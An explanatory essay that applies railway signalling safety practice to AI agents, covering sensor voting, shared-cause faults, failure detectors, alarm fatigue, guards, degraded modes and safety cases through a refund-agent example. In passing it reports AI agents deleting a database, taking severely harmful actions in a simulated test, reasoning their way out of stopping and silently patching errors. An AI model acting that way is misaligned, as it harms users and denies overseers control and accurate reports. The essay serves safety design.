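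A system can therefore correct only fewer than half of its sensors. For almost all systems of this kind, the maximum is *p*/2 − 1, rounded up to a whole number, which gives one wrong sensor out of three, two out of five, and none out of two.

Detecting that some sensors are wrong requires fewer correct sensors than correcting their readings. *Linear system security* (Tang, Kuijper and colleagues, 2017) defines a security index *δ* as the smallest number of sensors that would have to be wrong to imitate another normal state of the system. If fewer than *δ* sensors are wrong, the system can detect the error. If fewer than *δ*/2 are wrong, it can also correct the readings. In the paper's example, a system with seven sensors and an index of five can detect errors in any four sensors but correct errors in only two.

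Suppose three separate sensors watch one stretch of track, so *δ* = 3, and a train is standing on it.

| Sensors wrong | Reports | Do they disagree? | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Occupied, occupied, occupied | No | Occupied (correct) |
| 1 | Clear, occupied, occupied | Yes | Occupied (correct) |
| 2 | Clear, clear, occupied | Yes | Clear (false) |
| 3 | Clear, clear, clear | No | Clear (false) |

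If two sensors are wrong, a majority vote lets the next train onto the occupied track, even though the sensors disagree. A railway could instead treat the track as occupied whenever the sensors disagree. This is safe with up to two wrong sensors, but a single faulty sensor can stop the trains.

The theorem assumes an exact model of the system. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey of this field, notes that checking the condition for a large system can take an impractical amount of computation, and that the theory for noisy measurements processed as they arrive is still incomplete. Constant errors are also hard to detect if the real quantity can stay constant. A gauge that always reads 10 centimetres too high gives the same readings as a working gauge on a tank filled 10 centimetres higher. The readings then reveal the error only if other sensors contradict the gauge and most of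 them are right.

### When the sensors share a cause

The theorem holds only if the number of wrong sensors stays within a limit, whatever the reason they are wrong. A single fault that corrupts all three sensors on the track violates that condition.

Suppose each sensor independently misses one train in 1,000. The chance that at least two miss the same train is about

3 × 0.001² = 0.000003

or three in a million. Now suppose all three use one power supply, and a fault in it makes them all report "clear" for one train in 10,000. The chance of a false majority rises to about 103 in a million, some 34 times higher. Adding two more sensors on the same supply would make independent failures rarer still, but it would leave the 100 in a million from the power supply unchanged.

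Copies of data can share a fault even when they appear in different places. A customer's balance on a sales screen, in a weekly report and in an agent's tool result may all come from one database. On the Cambrian line, a single fault affected both the upload and the display. Similarly, a monitor model that reads the same incomplete tool results as the agent lacks the same information.

Manoj and colleagues found the same problem in scientific literature. Papers often quote a value from earlier work, and software may count each quotation as a new measurement, so copies of an early mistake can outnumber the correct values. The researchers conclude that statistics alone cannot reveal an error once it has become the majority, and that the remedy is to check values against a physical law or a record of where each one came from. With such a record, software can count only the original measurements.

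### Tests with a known answer

An active test gives the system a known input and checks that the output is correct. When track crews lay a shunt across the rails, the circuit should report "occupied", so a "clear" report proves that it has failed. Without the shunt, a "clear" report could also mean that the track was empty.

*Data Agents* (2026) describes a similar test for AI systems that write data-processing programs. The system creates a small artificial dataset that resembles the real data but is simple enough for a person or a model to work out the right result. If the program selects rows by the wrong column, for example, its answer will differ from the expected one. The system also gives more weight to results that several candidate programs agree on. Agreement is weaker evidence if one model wrote all the programs, because they may share the same misreading of the request.

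An active test covers only the conditions it reproduces. A company might keep an artificial customer with three invoices totalling £600 and have its agent look up that total every morning. This would reveal a broken connection or a wrong currency, but not a tool that drops everything after the first 1,000 rows, because three invoices never reach that limit. Similarly, the Fort Totten circuit passed when crews tested it near the transmitter. Companies also have to keep test records out of real work, as Knight Capital discovered when a trading desk used test data to quote prices.

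Pasqualetti and colleagues examine how much active tests can add. An attacker who replays old sensor readings can hide a change in the real system, but a new test signal exposes the replay because the recording does not respond to it. A frozen sensor would fail such a test for the same reason. However, they prove that in the worst case an active monitor can detect nothing that a good passive one cannot. In a linear system, the response to the test adds to the effect of the attack, so an attack that was invisible before stays invisible. That worst case requires an attacker who knows the whole system in detail. Accidental faults are rarely so well matched to the system, so active tests are more useful against them than the theorem might suggest.

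### Time stamps, sequence numbers and expiry

Time stamps would have exposed the old data at Wenzhou, but they are only as accurate as the clocks that produce them. If the sender's clock is a minute fast, a report that is 65 seconds old appears to be 5 seconds old.

Sequence numbers do not need a clock. If a receiver gets messages 41, 42 and 44, it knows that 43 is missing, and if 42 arrives twice, it can ignore the second copy. But if the sender stops after 44, the receiver cannot tell from the numbers. The sender therefore has to send a message at regular intervals even when the data has not changed, so that silence always indicates a fault. This regular message has to come from the part of the program that does the work, which was not the case on the Cambrian line.

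An expiry limit also has to allow for lost messages. Suppose a sensor reports once a second, and the network loses 1 percent of messages at random. If the data expires after three losses in a row, it will expire about once every 12 days without any real fault. If it expires after five, that will happen about once in 300 years. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so both figures are too optimistic, but they show how much two extra seconds can reduce unnecessary stops. The upper limit depends on the process being controlled, since five seconds matters little for a warehouse's stock but a lot for two trains that are close together.

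Vardhan (2026), in *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures*, recommends that companies monitor how fresh and complete their data is and whether its format has changed. The advice is sensible, although Vardhan gives no figures to support the claim in the title. Completeness matters as much as freshness for the agent that searches for unpaid invoices and finds none. If last night's import logged a finish time of 1:04 am and a total of 2,318 rows, the empty result probably means the customer owes nothing.

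None of these checks catches a value that is both new and false, like the reports at Fort Totten.

### Read-back

Read-back applies to commands rather than measurements. After an agent orders 20 boxes of tiles, it looks up the order in the database the warehouse works from and compares the product, quantity and address with what it asked for.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, provide evidence that the result of a run is a better guide to failure than the conversation. Their agents served simulated airline and shop customers, and a run counted as successful only if the database ended in the right state. An AI model that read the conversations judged 99 percent of the runs to be failures. When the researchers ranked the runs by the probability behind each verdict instead, the model scored 0.433, where 0.5 is what guessing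 would achieve and 1 means that every failed run ranks as more suspicious than every successful one. The judge was a fairly small model, so a stronger one might do better. But some successful and failed runs ended with the same polite transfer to a human, and no reader could tell those apart by their endings.

The agent has to read from the right place. Last night's copy of the database will not contain the order. If the agent reads from a temporary store that returns what it has just written, it will find a match even when the order never reached the warehouse. The agent also has to read at the right time, because a change can be delayed, as it was for the Railway customer whose deletion took 48 hours to take effect.

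### Data validation and tests for unusual inputs

Machine-learning engineers usually check data before it reaches a model. The simplest check compares the data with a schema, a description of the fields, types and units that should be present. This check would reject a balance of "H" or a date in the year 20262, but it would accept the wholesaler's outdated balance of £3,000 because that is a number, in pounds, in the right field.

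The crystal database shows what such checks can catch and what they can miss. In one run, the software extracted 816 values from scientific papers. It accepted 414, held 215 for review and rejected 187, recording a reason each time. The errors that got through were often genuine numbers in the wrong place. The software once read an electric field of "5 kV/cm" as a temperature of 5 K, which a range check would pass because physicists do measure crystals at that temperature.

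In a separate test with known errors, Manoj and colleagues combined checks on format, physics, agreement between sources and the predictions of a model. The combined checks found 81 percent of the errors, and 85 percent of the values they flagged were wrong. Without cleaning, 89 percent of the 20 largest values were errors. This matters for any system that searches for an extreme. For example, an agent looking for the cheapest supplier is more likely than chance to choose a price with a missing digit.

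Other methods learn what normal data looks like. *Automated Data Quality Validation in an End-to-End GNN Framework* (2025) trains a neural network on clean data to reproduce each row. The network reproduces unusual patterns less accurately than familiar ones, so a large error suggests a problem. The software flags a whole dataset if too many rows have errors above a threshold, and flags a field if its error is more than five standard deviations above the average. It may miss a false balance that resembles other customers' balances, because the network can easily reproduce it. The software also suggests a repaired value, but this is only a typical value and may be wrong for an unusual customer.

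Researchers call data from a different source than the training data "out-of-distribution". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that common tests for such data measure something else. Some tests check whether the model's internal features for an input are far from those it produced in training. Others check whether the model is unsure which label to choose. A model trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other, because it never learned features that distinguish animals from aircraft.

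In one experiment, they trained a model on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A test based on the distance between features scored 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the model's features for dogs overlapped with those for cats. Larger models, more training data and training on examples of unusual inputs did not remove the basic problem. They accept that a dog is easy to distinguish from a truck, but they object to expecting a model to do so when its training gave it no reason to learn the difference.

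A plausible wrong value is harder to detect than the dog. "Clear" is probably the most common report from a track circuit, and £3,000 is an ordinary balance, so even a perfect test for unusual inputs would pass both. The values are wrong only because they don't match the real track or the real debt, and the test has no access to either.

Naagarajan and Streif tried to detect agent failures by recording the model's internal activity at each step and measuring its distance from the activity in successful runs. This method scored 0.787 overall, but only 0.624 on failures in which no tool had reported an error. In most of the failures they studied, the agent gave up before finishing. An agent working normally on false data might be even harder to detect, because its internal activity could resemble that of a successful run.

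### Why most alarms are false

When faults are rare, even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. If a share *π* of runs fail, and the detector raises an alarm on a share *d* of failed runs and *f* of good ones, Bayes' rule gives

P(failed | alarm) = *dπ* / (*dπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

The best combined detector Naagarajan and Streif report at this setting caught 63.2 percent of failures and raised false alarms on 10 percent of good runs. For 10,000 runs, the results would be as follows.

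| Runs that fail | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 316 | 950 | 25% |
| 100 (1%) | 63 | 990 | 6% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 6 | 999 | 0.6% |

A stricter threshold halved the false alarms to 5 percent of good runs, but it also reduced the share of failures caught to 57.6 percent. If 1 percent of runs fail, only 10 percent of the alarms at this threshold would be real. For half of the alarms to be real at that failure rate, a detector that caught the original share of failures could raise an alarm on no more than about 0.6 percent of good runs.

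A second, independent test is more effective. If it had the same accuracy as the first and ran only after an alarm, the share of alarms that are real would rise from 6 to about 29 percent. But the two tests together would catch only 40 percent of failures, because each misses some. If both used the same false data, they would tend to fail in the same cases, and the second would add little.

According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers of safety systems set alarm thresholds low to avoid missing a dangerous event. When false alarms are frequent, operators trust the system less and respond more slowly or less often, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* reports that studies have found that between 74 and 99 percent of hospital alarms needed no attention or treatment.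 In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, a survey at Brazilian hospitals, 84.8 percent of nurses and 69.5 percent of nursing technicians said that frequent false alarms reduced attention or response.

Measured effects can be smaller than these opinions suggest. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm within 11 seconds and a low-severity one within 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour slowed the response to high-severity alarms by one second, and about five extra an hour did the same for low-severity alarms. However, confirming an alarm may mean only pressing a button, so these times do not show whether anyone then examined the patient.

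Experiments with drivers also give mixed results. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people ignored warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable, although several earlier studies had found that reliability mattered. The evidence supports the general concern about false alarms, but not a fixed threshold at which people stop responding.

Naagarajan and Streif advise using such a detector to rank runs for human review, with the threshold set by how many alarms a team can handle. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues that monitoring is most necessary when the stakes are high and an action is hard to reverse, such as transferring money or deleting records. If each alarm costs £5 of a clerk's time to check and 6 percent of alarms are real, finding one real failure costs about £83, which is worth paying to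 stop a mistaken £5,000 order but not a £20 one.

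## Railway safety practice applied to AI agents, and where it does not fit

An alarm prevents harm only if a safe response follows. When a track circuit fails safe, the signal turns red and staff have a procedure for moving trains without it. A company that connects an AI agent to an old system has to design these responses itself. It can borrow five railway practices: a defined safe state, a degraded mode, removal of suspect equipment from service, a safety case that outsiders review, and authority that grows in stages.

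### A refund agent and its ledger

Suppose a mail-order retailer uses an AI agent to issue refunds. The agent handles 400 requests a day, averaging £30 each. It reads the customer's message, looks up the order in a ledger from the 1990s and tells a payment company to return the money. The ledger posts each day's refunds at 2 am the next day.

On Monday a customer phones about an £80 lamp, and a clerk refunds the full amount. An hour later the customer's husband, who doesn't know this, e-mails to ask for the same refund. Let *P* be the amount paid for the order, *R* the refunds already made and *x* the new refund. The retailer's rule is

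*x* ≤ *P* − *R*

If *R* comes from the ledger, which shows no refund yet, the limit is £80 and the agent pays a second time. If *R* comes from the payment company, the limit is zero.

Ordinary software outside the model should apply this rule, because the agent might misread or ignore it. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who specialise in the safety of critical software, call such a check a guard and recommend guards for tasks where producing an answer is hard but checking it is simple. For example, software can easily compare £80 with zero, even when it is hard to work out what an angry customer is owed.

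### A safe state for refunds

The obvious safe state is to pay nothing and leave the request in the queue, but if the agent stops after telling the payment company to pay and before recording the refund, the next run may pay again. The retailer can prevent this by giving every refund a reference number before payment and having the payment company ignore a second instruction with the same number. After a stop, the software around the agent looks up any payment whose result is unknown and passes the queue to a clerk.

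The stop also has to work when the agent is the problem, so this software must be able to cancel the agent's access to the payment company. The agent needs its own way to end a task too. An Anthropic model lacked this in its security test.

The retailer can make each refund reversible for two hours by delaying the payment. Government advice favours this kind of design. In May 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). As quoted by TinyFish, they advise companies to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

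### When the agent may act, propose or stop

A degraded mode gives an agent narrower permissions when its information is doubtful. The retailer could use these rules.

| The agent | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| May act | The ledger is up to date, the refund passes the guard, the warehouse has scanned the returned goods, and the refund is £100 or less and goes to the original card | The agent pays, then checks the payment company's record |
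| May only propose | The refund is over £100 or goes to another account, the goods have not arrived, or the ledger is out of date | The agent drafts the refund and a clerk decides |
| Must stop | The payment company's records are unavailable, the day's refunds reach £15,000, or a payment has gone out without the guard's approval | No money leaves, and a clerk takes over the queue |

The ledger will normally differ from the payment company's records for refunds made since 2 am. If an earlier refund is missing from the ledger, the night run has probably failed, and one such case is enough to switch the agent to proposing refunds instead of making them. In that mode, its access token should not allow payments.

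Having a clerk approve each refund is weaker protection than it seems. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who follow an automated cue without looking at easily available evidence against it from people who know of such evidence and follow the cue anyway. The approval screen should therefore show the payment company's record beside the agent's draft. A persuasive explanation from the agent may not help. David Woods, a safety researcher at Ohio State University, mentions a study in which an AI's explanations did not improve how well the people and the machine performed together (Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*).

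Clerks also need enough time to approve refunds. If 40 refunds a day need approval and each takes five minutes, the work takes a little over three hours. When the night run fails, all 400 need approval, which takes about 33 hours, or most of the day for five people. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, warn that overloaded people end up responsible for automated actions they cannot control. A retailer that has cut its refund team to one clerk could not keep up with these approvals, so its degraded mode would not work in practice.

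Woods argues more generally that designers should treat people and software agents as partners in a joint activity and test how well they coordinate when something goes wrong. The evidence comes from a new analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, in which crews were sometimes unsure which system had authority over what, could not always see mode changes, and sometimes got control back late and abruptly. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend always showing the current mode and what would change it. The refund clerks should see "Proposing only: last night's ledger run failed" before the queue starts to grow.

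### Out of service until someone finds the cause

On Wednesday morning the missing refunds appear in the ledger and the two records match again. The agent should keep proposing payments rather than making them until someone can explain why the ledger fell behind. Letting it resume payments now would be similar to the mistake WMATA's crews made at Fort Totten, when they accepted one good test as proof that the unstable circuit was safe. If nobody can explain the delay, the retailer could let the agent resume payments with a £20 limit and have a clerk compare every payment with the ledger for a month.

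A capable agent can make this harder by correcting the errors it finds. If it notices missing refunds and fills them in from the payment company's list, customers get the right amounts while the night run keeps failing. Woods's aviation evidence includes automatic systems that compensated for another system's malfunction until the aircraft was in a state that was harder for the crew to recover from. The agent should report every correction it makes, and a rising number of corrections should count as a suspect indication.

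### A safety case for one use

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. For the refund agent, the team that wants to use it must show that it is safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps. Engineers describe the system's surroundings and what it must do there, analyse the hazards, write safety requirements and confirm that these cover the hazards. They then specify how the system will work, verify that it meets the requirements, and present the argument in an assurance case, a broader term for a safety case. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident to a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification; the mistakes were in the requirements or the analysis behind them. For example, nobody had properly addressed the hazard of a single false sensor reading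 on the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

AI makes both halves of the process harder. Nobody knows in detail how a trained model works, which weakens verification. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know where customers will use it, so the developer cannot analyse the hazards of those uses. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that whoever builds the application must do the hazard analysis. A retailer that relied on the model developer's safety report would repeat the mistake made on the Cambrian line, which relied on a borrowed safety case.

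Suppose the team's main evidence is that the agent agreed with clerks on 2,000 past refunds. Bloomfield and Rushby separate what a test measured from the useful claim people draw from it, which in this case is that the agent will pay the right amounts next month. They also ask whether the evidence would look the same if the claim were false. Here it might, because the past records were complete, so an agent that fails whenever the ledger is out of date would have scored just as well.

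They regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers in such arguments, and recommend recording specific doubts, called defeaters, that the case must answer. For example, an outside reviewer might ask whether the payment company knows about every refund. It doesn't, because clerks sometimes send cheques, which appear only in the ledger. *R* must therefore include both sources, but a cheque written today is in neither until 2 am. The retailer could make clerks log each cheque as they write it, in a list that the guard also reads.

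The document can be much shorter than one for an aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the necessary confidence varies enormously, and cite a simplified method for home fridges. A few pages might be enough for an agent handling refunds of up to £100, provided that the reviewer works outside the project and can refuse approval.

### Extending authority in stages

The retailer could first have the agent draft refunds that clerks do not see, and compare the drafts with the clerks' own decisions. The agent would then propose refunds, later make payments of up to £20, and finally make payments of up to £100. The five countries' guidance also recommends deploying agents gradually, starting with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

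The amount of evidence needed at each stage depends on the error rate the retailer wants to rule out. If the agent wrongly pays a share *p* of refunds, and errors are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* refunds is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−*np*</sup>

This falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. The retailer therefore needs about 3,000 refunds without an error to be reasonably confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. If half of the 400 daily refunds are for £20 or less, that takes 15 days. Reaching the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about four years.

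Errors with a common cause are not independent, so they break the assumption of independence. If the night run fails once in 60 days on average, it has a 78 percent chance of getting through a 15-day trial without failing. Before raising the limit, the retailer should therefore make the night run fail on purpose in a test copy of the ledger. Washington's regulator also attached conditions to each extension of automatic driving. AI models change faster than trains and track do. When the retailer switches to a new model, some of the old evidence no longer applies, and the agent should go back a stage.

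### When stopping does harm

Railway signalling can fail safe mainly because a train can usually stop safely, but stopping is not enough by itself. The signalling at Fort Totten had stopped detecting Train 214, so the next train hit it while it was standing still. Likewise, a refund request on hold has to stay on a list that someone reads.

Refunds suit the comparison well because they can wait. If the retailer has promised to pay within 14 days, a one-day stop does little harm, though a three-week stop breaks the promise. But if an agent that prepares the payroll finds on Thursday that the hours worked are incomplete, and staff expect their pay on Friday, paying nobody could be worse than paying some people the wrong amount. The company might pay everyone the same amount as last month and correct it later. This is a held value, like the one that probably kept the signal green at Wenzhou,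 but the company would be choosing it knowingly and marking it as provisional.

Governments have addressed the same problem in operational technology, the computers that run physical processes such as power and water supply. Joint guidance from December 2025, quoted in Inside Telecom's *CISA, Five Eyes Partners Guidance on AI Integration in OT Systems*, calls for AI systems to "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". When a process must continue, the safe state is therefore another way of running it, which staff have to practise.

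Stops also cost money, and people find ways around them. A clerk with 33 hours of approvals to do might click through them without reading, or lend the agent a login that can make payments. The joint guidance, CISA's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, lists "safety-process bypasses" among the risks of adding AI. The retailer can reduce the temptation by letting the agent keep paying refunds of up to £20 when the ledger is out of date, as long as they pass the guard. That would halve the clerks' work and limit the loss from a mistake to £20 per refund.

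Railway practice conflicts with research on joint activity over who should be able to override a safeguard. Jalaeian and colleagues argue that people should always be able to take full control, and cite the 737 MAX, whose pilots could not overcome the automation. Automatic train protection (ATP), however, exists partly to overrule drivers. A refund system can meet both aims if any clerk can stop the agent at once but nobody can lift the guard's limit without a colleague's approval.

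### Tasks that nobody can list in advance

A harder objection is that railway engineers know most of their hazards, while an AI agent can do almost anything. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) makes this point about nuclear power, which has long used several layers of protection. Reactors can fail in fairly few ways, but advanced AI systems can fail in much more varied ways, and it is harder to estimate how often their safeguards will fail. Duplicating hardware also helps less when the fault is in the software. The paper still treats the nuclear approach as a useful source of general principles.

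Bloomfield and Rushby would answer that hazards lie in a system's surroundings. An agent might pay a wrong refund because of a stale ledger, a misread e-mail or a fraudster's instructions, but the guard can block a second payment for the lamp without knowing which of these caused it. An agent with access only to refunds can do a limited number of harmful things. The retailer should list hazards based on the agent's permissions rather than its intended task, since PocketOS's agent was doing a routine job when it deleted a database.

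This answer fails for a general office assistant that can send e-mails, write code and move files. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) concede that correct behaviour is hard to specify or check for such agents, but argue that developers should stop trying to align opaque models, which they call intractable, and focus on using AI safely within a larger system. That goes too far, because Opus 5 took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulated exercise, though still far too often to do without external limits.

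Sometimes it is better not to use an agent. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest considering alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes. If the warehouse has scanned the goods and the customer wants the full price back on the same card, a short conventional program can issue the refund. The retailer then needs the agent only for messages that require interpretation.

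### An agent can ask questions

A relay has one input and cannot look for another. An agent that finds no earlier refund for the lamp can query the payment company, ask a clerk what an unfamiliar code means, or ask the customer whether anyone has already paid them. A company that stops its agent whenever something looks odd loses this advantage over railway equipment.

But an agent that can investigate may not do so, or may not act on the answer. Sidney Dekker and Woods, in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), call automation "literal-minded" if it cannot tell whether its model matches the real world. Some of Anthropic's models behaved this way even after collecting good evidence that their network was real. Unlike a relay, an agent can reason its way out of stopping.

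The retailer can get most of the benefit with an asymmetric rule. The agent may use anything it learns to become more cautious, either by proposing actions instead of taking them or by stopping. Only a person, or a check that does not depend on the agent's judgement, may restore its authority. If the agent thinks the ledger has recovered, it can present the evidence to a clerk.

### Are these methods too slow?

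*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) acknowledges that many engineers see traditional assurance as slow, costly and an obstacle to innovation. The complaint is stronger for AI, because a safety case that takes a year to write may describe a model the company no longer uses. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the US Department of Defense, links the slow adoption of many AI systems to uncertainty about requirements, testing and assurance. This is partly a reason to make the rules clearer, because a team that knows what evidence it must produce can start collecting it early.

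Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assurance should be more rigorous but also incremental, so that engineers update the assurance case as the system changes. They want software to do much of the updating, though they admit some of the tools are still immature.

The parts of the refund agent's case that cover the guard, the access token and the daily limit do not depend on the model. When the model changes, the team has to repeat the comparison with clerks and the tests with a failed night run, which might take a few weeks at the lower limits. The agent can keep proposing refunds during that time, so service continues and the retailer loses only some of the savings.

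The case for skipping the formal review is stronger when mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. An agent that suggests replies to questions about opening hours does not need a safety case. Woods's aviation evidence also gives a reason to add automatic safeguards sparingly, because they can themselves fail, give false alerts and make a problem harder to diagnose. If the payment company's interface often times out, a guard that stops all refunds each time could cause more trouble than the agent's mistakes. The retailer would then do better to retry for a few minutes before stopping, since the refunds can wait that long.
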